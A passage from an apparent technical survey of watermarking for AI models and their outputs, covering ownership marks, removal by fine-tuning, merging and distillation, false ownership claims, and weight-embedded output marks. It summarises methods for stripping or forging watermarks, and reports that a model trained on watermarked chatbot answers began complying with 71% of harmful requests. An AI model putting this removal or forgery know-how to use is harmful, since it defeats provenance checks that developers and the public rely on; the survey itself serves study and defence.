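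For language models, *Prompt2Fingerprint* found that its marks still worked after quantisation. The effects of pruning are less predictable. *CTCC* reports that the ProFlingo method tolerated merging and fine-tuning fairly well but did badly after pruning. *EverTracer* (2025) found that the HashChain scheme survived four kinds of pruning about equally well.

Merging combines the weights of two models, often two fine-tuned versions of the same base, to get the abilities of both. *CTCC* warns that this can weaken or erase an ownership mark while keeping the useful abilities. In principle, a mark like Uchida and colleagues' should fade gradually. If a share α of the merged weights comes from the marked model, each row's sum is α times the marked model's sum plus 1 − α times the other's. A bit flips only when the second term has the opposite sign to the first and is larger in magnitude. A learned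 answer to a secret prompt may not fade gradually, because the model's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights. Designers now test a wide range of mixtures. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), for example, merges marked models with others at nine ratios, from 10% marked to 90%.

Anyone can also reorder the neurons in a layer and adjust the next layer to match. The model then gives exactly the same outputs, so trigger sets and secret prompts are unaffected, but a detector that reads weights by their position may fail. Uchida and colleagues averaged the filters because an average doesn't depend on their order. Averaging doesn't protect against reordering the previous layer, which rearranges the inputs to each filter. An owner who has kept the original weights can often match the neurons up again.

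### Distillation and deliberate removal

Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of an old one. The new model has its own weights, so a message stored in the old model's weights doesn't carry over. The new model usually doesn't learn the trigger set either, because whoever trains it queries the old model with ordinary inputs, not the secret ones. For a watermark to survive in copies made this way, the owner has to put it in the old model's ordinary outputs.

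The best systematic comparison of these threats is now five years old and covers only image classifiers. *How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) tested eleven schemes, including Uchida's and Adi's, against a large collection of removal methods. A removal counted as successful if the copy lost at most five percentage points of accuracy. Every scheme failed against at least one method, but only some combinations of methods removed every mark.

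Training a new model on the old one's answers was the most effective way to remove a watermark overall, but it was slow and needed a lot of data. On ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million pictures, it took at least 500,000 pictures, and the fastest version took about a quarter as long as training a model from scratch. Reordering neurons defeated only one scheme, DeepSigns. Uchida and colleagues' mark resisted every direct change to the weights except one that Lukas and colleagues designed.

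They counted a mark as present if it matched better than 95% of unmarked models would. This meant matching 58% of the bits in Uchida and colleagues' scheme, and 15% of the triggers on a ten-class task in Adi and colleagues' scheme. An owner in a legal dispute would need a much closer match, so more of the marks would have failed.

Results for language models are similar. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier tests mostly covered changes people make for innocent reasons. They completely bypassed ten recent schemes while keeping the models useful. A parameter watermark is therefore good evidence against someone who copies a model carelessly or fine-tunes it for a product, but an owner can't count on it against someone who knows the scheme and tries to defeat it.

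### Identifying a model that carries no mark

An owner who released a model without a watermark can still look for features that its descendants inherit. Some methods look for these features in the weights. *SELF* (2025) uses the singular values and eigenvalues of the weight matrices. Singular values describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs, and reordering the matrix's rows or columns doesn't change them. On 65 models from seven families, *SELF* recognised 97.9% of descendants at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 88.8% and 62.7% for two earlier methods. All three methods missed a model that contained only a small share of its source model, TinyLlama. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that older weight-based methods also weaken after extensive fine-tuning, while its own similarity score stayed close to 1.

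Other methods need only queries. *SetPrint* (2026) collects 200 responses from each of two models and compares how their answers change when the prompts contain typing errors. Models whose answers change in the same way may be related. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes LeafBench, a benchmark for such methods with 149 models, including fine-tuned, merged and distilled versions.

These methods don't reduce the model's quality, and they work on models already in circulation, but they provide weaker evidence. An owner with a random key can calculate the chance of a false match, while one with a similarity score has to estimate it by comparing the score with those of unrelated models. A false positive rate of 1%, measured on a few dozen models, is much higher than the one in 40 million that 30 matching triggers can achieve.

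### False claims of ownership

All these calculations assume that the person claiming the model is honest. With Uchida and colleagues' scheme, a dishonest person could claim somebody else's model by drawing a random matrix and reversing the signs in every row that gives the wrong bit. The matrix would still look random, and the model would match all 256 bits.

As with content watermarks, a cryptographic commitment to the key, published in advance, prevents an accuser from fitting the key to a model that appears later. The commitment keeps the key secret and prevents the owner from changing it afterwards. Adi and colleagues suggest posting it on a public, time-stamped record such as a blockchain.

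Commitments also help when a thief adds a second mark to a stolen model. Both marks may test positive, but the original owner's commitment has the earlier date. In Adi and colleagues' experiments, the original triggers survived further training better than the added ones.

But an accuser can prepare a false claim of ownership before the victim's model exists. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this with adversarial examples, which are pictures changed slightly so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. Such pictures often fool other classifiers in the same way, so an accuser can register a set of them as a "trigger set" and later claim models unrelated to their own.

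On a ten-class task, an independent model with a different design and different training data gave the registered answer on 94.3% of the triggers. Answers chosen honestly at random would have matched on about 10%. Preparing the false claim took a few hours on one processor, and the accuser's model could be noticeably less accurate than the victim's. Liu and colleagues also succeeded against Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service, without knowing anything about its design or training data. At the threshold they considered most realistic, the false claims worked against every scheme they tested.

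Methods that leave the model unchanged have the same problem. *FIT-Print* (2025) shows that false ownership claims succeed against several of them, and proposes requiring the owner's test to produce a specific target instead of just similar outputs.

A trusted judge could choose the triggers and their answers. The owner could not then pick convenient ones, so the calculation for answers chosen honestly at random would apply again. However, every owner would have to register with the judge before releasing a model, even though most models never end up in a dispute.

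The judge could instead test the accuser's triggers on independent models the judge has trained. If those models also "match", the triggers prove nothing. Liu and colleagues warn that an accuser who can query the judge often enough could learn to get around this check, so the judge would have to limit the number of claims or charge for them.

Developers can also train their own models to resist adversarial examples. In one test, this training cut false matches from 94.3% to 32.5% but lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. The false matches were still just above 29%, Liu and colleagues' realistic threshold for Adi and colleagues' scheme.

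Once an owner has shown the triggers in court, anyone who saw them can train a stolen model to answer them normally, so those triggers may not work as evidence again. Adi and colleagues suggest preparing several trigger sets and revealing one at a time, or using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing why. They had not found a version efficient enough for practical use with their scheme.

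Registration also doesn't protect developers who never register their models, because a thief who marks a copy and registers it will hold the earliest registration date.

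## Can a model's parameters make its outputs carry a watermark?

The provider's software adds most content watermarks during or just after generation. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls the software that runs it and can skip this step. To watermark such a model's outputs, the developer has to change its weights before release so that ordinary generation produces marked output. Ownership watermarks are also embedded in the weights, but they are detectable only in the weights or in the model's answers to secret inputs. An output watermark embedded in the weights should be detectable in every image the model generates, or in every text that is long enough.

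### An image decoder that adds the message

In Stable Signature, Fernandez and colleagues change only the generator's decoder. They work in two stages:

1. They train an encoder and an extractor together to hide and read 48-bit messages, as for a post-hoc mark. They then keep the extractor and discard the encoder.
2. They choose one message and fine-tune the generator's decoder until the extractor reads that message in every picture the decoder makes.

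Let $x$ be the picture that the original decoder makes from some latent, $x'$ the picture that the new decoder makes from the same latent, $m$ the chosen message and $m'$ the extractor's estimate of it. The second stage reduces

$$L = \text{error}(m, m') + \lambda\,\text{difference}(x, x').$$

Training the new decoder takes fewer than 500 pictures and about a minute on one graphics processor. The decoder puts the mark in textured areas and leaves plain backgrounds almost unchanged. Generation takes no longer than before. The rest of the generator stays the same, so the mark also appears when the model edits or enlarges pictures. The mark is weaker when the model fills in only part of an existing photograph, where the extractor read 89% of the bits correctly, compared with 99% in fully generated pictures.

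At a false positive rate of one in a billion, the detector detected 99% of unedited watermarked pictures and 84% of those cropped to a tenth of their area. After a combination of cropping, brightening and JPEG compression, it detected 65%. The extractor's bits on unmarked pictures were at first biased and correlated, so Fernandez and colleagues had to correct the extractor to make the calculated false positive rate trustworthy.

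A developer can also give each customer a copy of the model whose pictures carry a different message. In a simulation with 100,000 customers, the detector identified the right customer for 98% of unedited pictures and 40% of pictures with the combined edit. It never picked the wrong customer, because it used a strict threshold and treated doubtful pictures as unmarked.

Fernandez and colleagues found that when two customers average the weights of their decoders, the bits on which their messages agree survive and the others become random. Video distributors face the same problem when subscribers mix their copies, and the codes they use to trace leaks should help here too. A single customer can try to remove the mark by fine-tuning the decoder, but when Fernandez and colleagues tested this, visible artefacts appeared before the bit accuracy had fallen much.

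The mark is much easier to remove for someone who has the original, unmarked decoder. Passing a picture through the original image encoder and decoder erased the mark with little loss of quality, and a user could also replace the marked decoder with the original. Fernandez and colleagues point out that the developer doesn't have to release the original. That only works if the unmarked version isn't already in circulation.

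According to *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, later designers have also marked the U-Net, the network that removes the noise. In *Beyond Semantic Prompts*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) train a U-Net to embed any 48-bit message that is specified by special words in the prompt. Their scheme relies on the provider to assemble each prompt, so it suits an online service better than an open release.

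### Training a language model to imitate a watermarked one

A language model has no separate decoder that turns finished ideas into words, so the mark has to affect the token probabilities themselves. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, asked whether a model could learn to do this by imitation. Their teacher was Llama 2 7B with ordinary watermarking software switched on, and their student was the same model without the software. They trained the student in two ways:

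- **By matching probabilities.** At each position in a large collection of ordinary text, the teacher's software computes the watermarked probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The two models need the same vocabulary.
- **By learning from samples.** The teacher writes 640,000 marked passages, and the student trains on them as it would on any other text. This needs only the teacher's output.

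They then had each model write 200-token texts and computed the median p-value:

| Watermark | Teacher | Student, matched probabilities | Student, samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed green list | $6\times10^{-16}$ | $2\times10^{-17}$ | $2\times10^{-15}$ |
| Green list, one preceding token | $4\times10^{-18}$ | $7\times10^{-9}$ | $8\times10^{-7}$ |
| Green list, two preceding tokens | $9\times10^{-18}$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
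| Aaronson's rule, two preceding tokens | $1\times10^{-75}$ | $2\times10^{-12}$ | $3\times10^{-17}$ |
| Aaronson's rule, four preceding tokens | $4\times10^{-72}$ | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The student doesn't have the key or the hash function, so in effect it has to memorise which tokens the teacher favours after which others. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so hashing one preceding token gives 32,000 green lists. Hashing two gives about a billion, most of which the student never sees in training. Training five times as long lowered the p-value for the two-token green list only from 0.1 to 0.012.

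The watermark also makes the text worse. Perplexity was 11.8 for unmarked Llama 2, 16.5 for the teacher with a one-token green list, and 17.6 and 19.2 for the two students trained to imitate it. Most of the increase comes from the green list, and imitation adds a little more.

Users can't remove the learned watermark by changing the sampling settings, and lower temperatures made it easier to detect. But further training on ordinary text did remove it. Gu and colleagues suggest using the method for models that people rarely fine-tune, such as finished chatbots.

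If a developer can easily train a student model to produce a watermark, a forger can do the same by training a model on watermarked text. Gu and colleagues collected watermarked answers from Llama 2-Chat, which refused every harmful request in their test, and trained another model, Alpaca-7B, on them. Alpaca-7B then answered 71% of the harmful requests, and those answers had a median p-value of 0.002 on the watermark test.

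### Adding secret noise to the weights

A developer can also edit the weights directly. In *Yet Another Watermark for Large Language Models*, Bao, Shi and colleagues (2025) multiply the output-layer weights of a secret half of the vocabulary by 1.1, which usually raises those tokens' scores. On Llama 3 8B, this gave an average z-score of 6.5, against 7.3 for a green list. It raised perplexity from 3.82 to 3.93, while the green list raised it to 5.08. However, unmarked text scored −1.4 on average instead of 0, probably because a few common words make up much of any text and more of them happened to fall outside the secret half. With another key, unmarked text could score above 0, which could produce false positives. Bao and colleagues tested whether the watermark survives edits to the text, but not whether it survives fine-tuning or merging the model.

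*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) uses a test that avoids this problem. The developer draws a random number from a bell curve with a small standard deviation σ for every weight in one layer, and adds it to that weight. These random numbers are the key, ξ. The developer releases the changed model and keeps the original.

To test a text $y$, the developer takes the original model and calculates, for each weight in that layer, how much a small increase in the weight would raise the log-probability of the text. These numbers form the gradient, $g$. If the marked model wrote the text, the key had pushed the weights towards making such text more likely, so the key and the gradient should point in slightly similar directions. The score measures this:

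$$\psi = \frac{\sum_i \xi_i g_i}{\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}.$$

Suppose the layer has three weights, σ is 0.02, the key is 0.02, −0.01 and 0.03, and the gradient is 2, −1 and 2. The numerator is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.06 = 0.11, and the gradient's length is 3, so ψ = 0.11 / (0.02 × 3) ≈ 1.8. In a real layer, small agreements between the key and the gradient add up over millions of weights.

If the text is independent of the key, ψ follows a standard normal distribution exactly, because the key is a random vector with the same spread in every direction and the gradient's direction makes no difference. A threshold of 2.33 therefore gives a 1% false positive rate for any such text, whether a person or a model wrote it. Block and colleagues stress that a guarantee covering only text from the original model would not protect human writers.

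In experiments, GaussMark was somewhat harder to detect and less robust to edits than a green list, but it preserved text quality much better. It adds no time to generation, though each check requires running the original model and computing a gradient. The published detection test uses the prompt, which the person checking an essay rarely has. Leaving the prompt out makes the gradient less informative but doesn't affect the false positive rate. The original weights must stay secret, because anyone who subtracts them from the released weights gets the key. GaussMark can't usefully mark a model that people already have in unmarked form.

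More noise strengthens the mark but makes the text worse. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) reduces this conflict by training a GaussMark model further. The model writes responses, and reinforcement learning with ψ as the reward adjusts its weights to produce text with a higher score. Training on this reward alone would lower the quality of the text. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original model, but strengthening the mark requires moving away from it. *MarkTune* instead penalises the model for assigning low probability to good human text, or for differing from a stronger model. With the usual penalty, the method did no better than GaussMark at the same text quality.

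The exact false positive rate stays the same because the key and the reference model don't change. Zhao and colleagues report that, on two models and two writing tasks, detection was close to that of strong sampling-based schemes at similar text quality.

### What fine-tuning and merging do to the mark

Like an ownership mark, a useful output mark has to survive fine-tuning and merging. In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present their own scheme, OpenMark, and a platform for testing whether marks survive these changes. They had noticed that a student model learns only part of a fixed green-list rule, while the detector still tests for all of it. In OpenMark, a small network selects which tokens to favour based on the preceding ten words, and it is trained together with the language model. The rule can then adapt to what the model can learn, and the detector uses the adapted rule.

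OpenMark is also designed to help the mark survive later changes to the model. Fine-tuning on ordinary text weakens a mark mainly because such text contains many tokens that the mark makes less likely. Xue and colleagues therefore generate text that favours those tokens, use it to estimate which change to the weights would erase the mark fastest, and train the model so that a step in that direction does little damage to the mark.

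They compared OpenMark on Llama 3 8B with three earlier schemes, two of them Gu and colleagues' imitation method with different watermarks. The table gives the share of 200-token texts that the detector caught, with the best earlier scheme in each case:

| Change to the model | OpenMark, 5% FPR | Best earlier, 5% FPR | OpenMark, 1% FPR | Best earlier, 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | 92% | 84% |
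| Weights rounded to 4 bits (GPTQ method) | 94% | 94% | 79% | 81% |
| Half the weights pruned (Wanda method) | 96% | 93% | 84% | 80% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked model | 57% | 34% | 28% | 14% |
| 300 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics | 70% | 48% | 43% | 22% |
| 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics | 37% | 23% | 17% | 8% |

After the equal merge with the unmarked version, OpenMark's AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the earlier method that Xue and colleagues plotted beside it. This merge is a harsher test than their threat model requires, because they assume the developer keeps the unmarked version private. Rounding and pruning do little harm to the watermark, but fine-tuning for a new purpose removes most of the usable signal, even from the scheme that Xue and colleagues designed to withstand it.

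A separate team found the same pattern with a different scheme. *OpenStamp* (2026) changes the output layer to favour certain tokens, which vary with the model's internal state at each point in the text. The detector compares the text's probability under the marked and unmarked models. In *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) had marked models write 64-token continuations and counted a text as marked if it was at least 100 times as probable under the marked model as under the unmarked one.

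For text written by the unmarked model, this ratio averages exactly 1, so it reaches 100 or more at most 1% of the time. This guarantee doesn't cover human writing, but the guarantee for GaussMark's test does. In practice, none of the 500 continuations from each unmarked model tested positive.

The detector caught 94.8% of texts from watermarked Llama 2 7B and 85.4% from watermarked Mistral 7B. Rounding the weights to 8 bits or pruning 30% of them barely changed these rates. But when Shekhar and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 500 steps on about two million tokens of web text, the rates fell to 28.8% and 11.6%. They left the watermarked output layer unchanged, but the earlier layers changed enough to shift the output probabilities. The models' fit to ordinary text improved slightly, so a user could weaken the watermark this way without making the model worse by that measure.

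The mark had weakened but not vanished. The AUC was still 0.975 for Llama and 0.930 for Mistral, so the detector would have caught many more marked texts with a lower threshold, or with several texts from the same source. Shekhar and colleagues also derived a formal upper limit on the share of marked texts that the detector could miss. The limit was 100% for all eight models they tested, so it doesn't guarantee that the detector would catch any marked texts.

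### A proof that the mark can't be removed, and its assumptions

Zhang and colleagues' random-walk theorem shows that a capable enough attacker can remove any watermark from a text. Someone who could train an equally good model from scratch also has no need to remove a watermark from the weights. A proof of unremovability therefore has to assume that the attacker's knowledge is limited. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) gives such a proof for a simple scheme.

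The last layer of some language models has a bias for each token, a constant that it adds to the token's score in every context. Christ and colleagues add a secret random number to each bias, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation ε. To check a text, the detector adds up the secret numbers for each distinct token in it. The total should be near zero for unrelated text and clearly positive for marked text.

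The secret numbers form a vector with one coordinate for each of the $n$ tokens in the vocabulary, and its length is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. An attacker who knew the vector's direction could remove the watermark by moving the biases that far in the opposite direction. An attacker who doesn't know it has to guess, and in so many dimensions almost any guess is nearly at right angles to the true direction. A change of length $d$ in a guessed direction therefore typically moves the biases only about $d/\sqrt{n}$ along the secret vector.

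With 50,000 tokens, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 224. Even an attacker who guesses three standard deviations better than average, a one-in-740 chance, needs a change about 75 times as long as the mark, which would ruin the model.

This result assumes that an attacker who sees the marked biases knows only that the originals are normally distributed around them. It also measures damage to the model as distance from the original biases. Detection from text alone further assumes that the attacker changes only the last layer's biases, and that the text contains enough different tokens and enough points where several next tokens were plausible. Christ and colleagues argue that attackers who change other weights would gain little, but leave the proof to future work.

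The first assumption fails for many current models. Xue and colleagues point out that Llama, Qwen and Mistral have no such biases, so a developer would have to add them. An attacker would know that the original values were all zero and could delete the added biases. A developer could instead add noise to existing weights, whose original values the attacker doesn't know, but the proof for text doesn't cover that case. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who fine-tunes the model, because new training text gives the attacker knowledge of what good output looks like. The losses that Shekhar and colleagues measured after a short fine-tuning run show how much effect that knowledge can have, though they tested a different scheme.

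Christ and colleagues tested the scheme on two OPT models, with responses of about 300 tokens. With ε at 0.5 or more, the detector caught at least 80% of marked responses at a false positive rate of 1%. They then simulated an attacker who adds fresh noise to the biases. When this noise was as strong as the mark, detection stayed above 80% for ε of at least 0.6. When it was twice as strong and ε was 1, the detector still caught at least half of the responses, but the quality score assigned by another model was 0 out of 100, compared with about 60 for unmarked text.

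The theorem's guarantee is much weaker at practical settings than it appears. It limits the probability of a missed detection to about $e^{-\varepsilon^4 T}$, where $T$ is the number of different tokens in the text. With ε at 0.3, this limit only starts to be useful at about 125 different tokens, and most of the test responses had fewer than 100.

### When one model learns from another's marked text

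Gu and colleagues trained their student models to pick up a watermark. A model can also pick one up by accident, or against the wishes of whoever trains it. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, call marked text radioactive if it leaves a detectable trace in a model trained on it. This trace can help detect distillation, which defeats ordinary ownership marks.

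In one experiment, Llama 2-Chat 7B wrote 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens in all, both with and without a green-list watermark. The watermark hashed the two preceding tokens to choose each green list, which held a quarter of the vocabulary. An older model, Llama 7B, was then fine-tuned on mixtures in which 0% to 100% of the text was watermarked.

Running the usual detector on the new model's answers works badly. The model has learned a preference only after the particular pairs of tokens that occurred in its marked training text, and most pairs in a fresh answer are different. When the new model's weights are available, Sander and colleagues use a "reading mode" instead:

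1. They feed marked text from the first model into the suspect model. If the first model's owner kept records of what it wrote for the suspect's developer, they use those. If not, they use new marked text of a similar kind.
2. At each position, they take the token that the suspect model predicts next and check whether it is green.
3. They count each combination of two preceding tokens and a prediction only once. They also skip a position if its two preceding tokens have already occurred earlier in the passage, because a model may just copy what followed them the first time.

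Without the third step, an innocent model could test positive merely because it was reading marked text.

The test needs many tokens because the trace is faint. If training had raised the green share from 25% to only 25.5%, the test would need about 136,000 separate predictions to reach a p-value of one in 100,000. Sander and colleagues score up to millions of predictions.

With 5% of the fine-tuning text marked, or about 700,000 tokens, the p-value was below one in 100,000. Good records make the evidence much stronger. When only 0.1% of the recorded text had gone into the training data, the typical p-value was about one in 600,000, though it varied widely between runs. When 5% had, the typical p-value was about one in $10^{16}$. The marked text made little difference to the new model's average score on standard question sets, so its developer would have no obvious sign that it was there.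 A tester can also run the test through an API, by prompting the model and scoring its answers after likely token pairs, but the test is then orders of magnitude weaker.

A positive result is evidence that the model trained on text carrying the owner's mark, but it doesn't show that anyone copied the owner's model on purpose. Sander and colleagues mention crowd workers who use ChatGPT for tasks that a developer pays them to do by hand. Marked text may also reach a training set through web pages.

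Newer results extend this to distortion-free watermarks and to reasoning. *TextSeal* reports a test in which a 14-billion-parameter model wrote out solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on them. The larger model watermarked its solutions with TextSeal, Aaronson's rule or ten-round SynthID-Text, each hashing the three preceding tokens. All three watermarks left clear traces in the smaller model.

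This result is compatible with that of Gu and colleagues, whose students learned Aaronson's rule poorly when the hash used three or more tokens, because the tests differed. They looked for the watermark in single 200-token texts on new subjects, while the TextSeal test pooled the student's predictions over the same solutions it had trained on, where any trace should be strongest. A company that suspects a competitor of distilling its model would therefore have the best chance of detecting it if it kept the answers it sold to that competitor.

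## How do the goals and threat models of content and parameter watermarks differ?

A content watermark is evidence about one item, such as a picture or an essay, while a parameter watermark is evidence about a model. A weight-embedded output watermark has features of both, because the developer changes the model but the detector examines its output.

| | Content watermark | Parameter watermark | Weight-embedded output watermark |
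|---|---|---|---|
| What carries the mark | One text, image or video | The weights, or the model's answers to secret inputs | The weights, and through them every ordinary output |
| Question answered | Did this item come from a generator that uses this key? | Is this model a copy or descendant of mine? | Did this item come from my released model or a descendant? |
| Who embeds it | The provider's software, in each output | The model's owner, once, before release | The developer, once, before release |
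| Who checks, and how often | Platforms, newsrooms, the public and the provider; up to billions of items | The owner or a court's expert; a few suspect models | The developer, or people with access to its detector; any number of items |
| What the checker needs | The item, and usually the key or a trained decoder | The key, and either the suspect's weights or a way to query it | The item and the key; for some schemes also the original model |
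| What the adversary has and wants | The item, and perhaps a detector to query; wants to remove the mark or put it on something else | All the weights; wants a useful model of untraceable origin. A false accuser wants an innocent model to match | All the weights and outputs; wants unmarked content |
| Changes the mark must survive | Compression, cropping, paraphrase, regeneration | Fine-tuning, pruning, rounding, merging, distillation | Changes to the model and then to the item |
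| Harm of a false positive | A genuine photograph loses credibility, or a student faces an accusation | An innocent developer faces a lawsuit or loses a product | The same as for a content watermark |
| Harm of a missed mark | One fake passes as unmarked | A copier keeps profiting from the model | Spam or fakes from the model stay untraced |

### Many items from strangers, or a few suspect models

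Gowal and colleagues expect social media sites, search engines and collectors of training data to check most content shared online. Decoders would then run orders of magnitude more often than encoders, so a slow decoder could delay the whole system. Some of these checks serve the provider itself. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* gives the example of a developer that scrapes the web and uses a private key to avoid training a new model on its old model's output.

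An owner who suspects a handful of models can put far more effort into testing each one and can collect more evidence. A content detector may have only a short post to examine, whereas an owner can send a suspected model another thousand questions. Suppose a mark raises the average score of each answer by only 0.2 standard deviations. No detector could reliably find it in one answer, but the combined score of 1,000 independent answers would average 0.2 × √1,000 ≈ 6.3 standard deviations above the unmarked average. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* describes an ownership mark that is tested this way. The owner asks 1,000 questions in French and pools the answers, each up to 200 tokens long. The test succeeded even when a program designed to remove green-list watermarks had paraphrased every answer.

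Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* that such schemes are stronger than they need to be. The French mark comes from training a model to imitate a green-list watermark, which has to be detectable in a single text. When they retested it on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on French test questions fell only from 64% to 61%. But on French story prompts, perplexity rose from 4.6 to 28.3, and an AI judge's average score for the writing fell from 7.8 to 3.7. The original evaluation had understated this damage, partly because the figure reported as perplexity was average entropy. Halving the bias from δ = 4 to δ = 2 still left perplexity more than twice as high as without the mark, and at δ = 1 the mark was too weak to detect reliably.

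Their remedy is to raise the scores of only those green tokens that the model already scores almost as highly as its first choice. This puts the mark in fewer places and avoids promoting words to which the model gives a low probability. To check a suspect, the owner runs the original model over the suspect's answers to find those near-ties. This is practical for a thousand answers but would take too much computation for a billion web pages.

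### What would count as proof

A platform that scans a billion items has to plan for false alarms, and it can correct a wrong label on appeal. An owner who tests 50 suspect models at a false positive rate of one in a million has only a one-in-20,000 chance of any false match, so the possibility of a chance match is rarely the weakest point of the evidence in court. The other side is more likely to question whether the owner chose the key honestly, which an earlier public commitment to the key can help to show, or whether a genuine match has an innocent explanation. For example, the suspect may have a licence, or both companies may have lawfully built on the same marked open-weight model.

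The developers of the French mark say that legal claims of ownership typically need evidence besides the watermark, such as records of training data, computing logs or electricity bills. They noted in 2025 that no precedent had settled whether open-weight model licences are enforceable.

The two tests also need protection from different people. A forged content watermark usually benefits an outsider, while a false ownership claim benefits the person who supplies the key and runs the test. A provider can therefore protect a content detector mainly by keeping secrets and limiting queries, but a court has to control how the claimant prepares the evidence.

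### What each attacker has to preserve

An attacker who removes a content watermark only needs the item to remain usable. For example, a student can change an essay's argument as long as the essay would still get the same grade. But the attacker has to repeat the work for each new item and, with text, usually can't check whether the watermark is gone.

An attacker has to remove a parameter watermark only once to remove it from every later answer. The attacker has the weights and can retrain them offline for as long as money allows. But the model has to stay good at everything its customers use it for, and retraining may damage its performance on tasks the attacker didn't think to test. Nasery and colleagues define an attack's success as the share of the owner's secret queries that fail to reveal the mark while the model still gives useful answers. They assume that the attacker doesn't know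 the random choices behind the mark and has no other equally good model to answer with.

The company that runs a suspect model also controls the service during the test, so it can refuse strange questions, add instructions or rewrite the answers. No one can alter a picture in this way once it has been submitted to a detection website. The French mark's developers asked an AI judge to pick out the queries used in ownership tests. It recognised the gibberish prompts of an earlier method but none of the French questions.

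For output watermarks embedded in a model's weights, Xue and colleagues assume that the user can alter both the released model and its text, while the owner keeps the original model and the detector private. These alterations can compound, so if fine-tuning the model halves a text's z-score and paraphrasing the text halves it again, a score of 6 falls to 1.5.

*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) proposes judging all these marks on the same measures. It defines the success rate of a removal attack as one minus the true positive rate, and the success rate of a forgery as the false positive rate. It also suggests reporting coverage, the share of tested changes under which both error rates stay acceptable. Coverage is a sensible summary for innocent changes, such as compression or ordinary fine-tuning, but it is misleading for deliberate attacks, because a mark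 that survives 29 of 30 attacks has 97% coverage and still fails against anyone who knows the thirtieth.

### Four cases

A content watermark can help trace an anonymous fake photograph. If the generator added one that survived, a detector can link the picture to the company that holds the key, but usually not to the person who requested it, unless the payload identifies the user. A parameter watermark can't help, because the investigator has no model to inspect or query. A weight-embedded output watermark would help if the picture came from a marked open-weight generator whose user had not replaced the marked part. A negative result proves little, because all these marks exist only if a provider chose to add them, as *From Models to Services* (2026) points out.

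In the second case, the owner of a model believes that a competitor's chatbot runs on stolen weights. Until a court orders the competitor to disclose the weights, the owner needs a parameter watermark it can detect by querying the chatbot. The owner's ordinary content watermark won't appear if the weights were stolen, because a thief runs the model with different software. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, give this as the reason most text watermarks can't identify a model. If the chatbot's answers do carry the owner's content watermark, the competitor may instead be passing its customers' questions to the owner's service, or it may have trained its own model on the owner's output.

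The owner may also want to know who leaked the weights. Xu, Yue and colleagues describe an example from January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a large model called Miqu to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal model and that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. A different mark in each customer's copy could identify the source of such a leak. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) presents a way to make these copies without training each one separately. The owner trains a set of small adapters once and merges a different combination into each copy. The combinations follow a Tardos code, which is designed to trace customers who mix their copies, much as film distributors trace leaked videos.

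A parameter watermark only helps if the owner adds it before the model leaks. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) gives this as one reason to use methods that recognise an unmarked model from its behaviour.

The third case is a spammer who downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on advertisements and posts the output from hundreds of accounts. The spammer's software adds no content watermark, and investigators can't check for a parameter watermark because they have the posts but don't know where the model is running. They can only look for a weight-embedded output watermark, which fine-tuning may have weakened badly. After 1,500 steps of fine-tuning, for example, the detector for Xue and colleagues' OpenMark scheme caught only 37% of single 200-token texts at a false positive rate of 5%.

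Testing the posts together could still reveal the watermark. If scores for marked and unmarked text follow bell curves of equal width, that detection rate means marked text scores about 1.3 standard deviations higher on average. Twenty independent posts would then have a combined score about 5.8 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. With posts of 50 tokens, reaching that score would take about 80 posts. Spam posts that repeat one sales pitch aren't independent, so they would provide less evidence, and investigators first have to establish that the posts come from one source. Even a strong result would identify only the model, which thousands of other people may have downloaded too.

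In the last case, a rival has trained its own model on the answers of the owner's model. Ordinary ownership marks rarely carry over to such a copy. *DeepTracer* (2025) tries to change this by tying the mark closely to the model's main task, so that a copy trained on the outputs learns both together. Without such a mark, the owner has to look for the trace that watermarked text leaves in a model trained on it, so a content watermark becomes evidence about a model. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) describes the same approach for image-processing networks, where copies inherit a pattern that the owner can recognise. It also cites tests in which further adaptation of the copy weakened such traces.

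### Using both kinds together

A provider can put an ownership mark in the weights and also have its software add a content watermark to each answer. If the weights leak, the content watermark disappears but the ownership mark remains. *Dynamic watermarks in images generated by diffusion models* (2025) proposes putting a fixed QR code in the diffusion model to show ownership and a changing mark in each image to trace it.

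Having both watermarks also helps to distinguish the second case from the fourth. A suspect model that gives the secret answers probably contains the owner's weights. One that shows traces of the content watermark but doesn't give the secret answers is more likely to have been trained on the outputs, though it could also be a copy of the owner's model whose secret answers were erased by fine-tuning.

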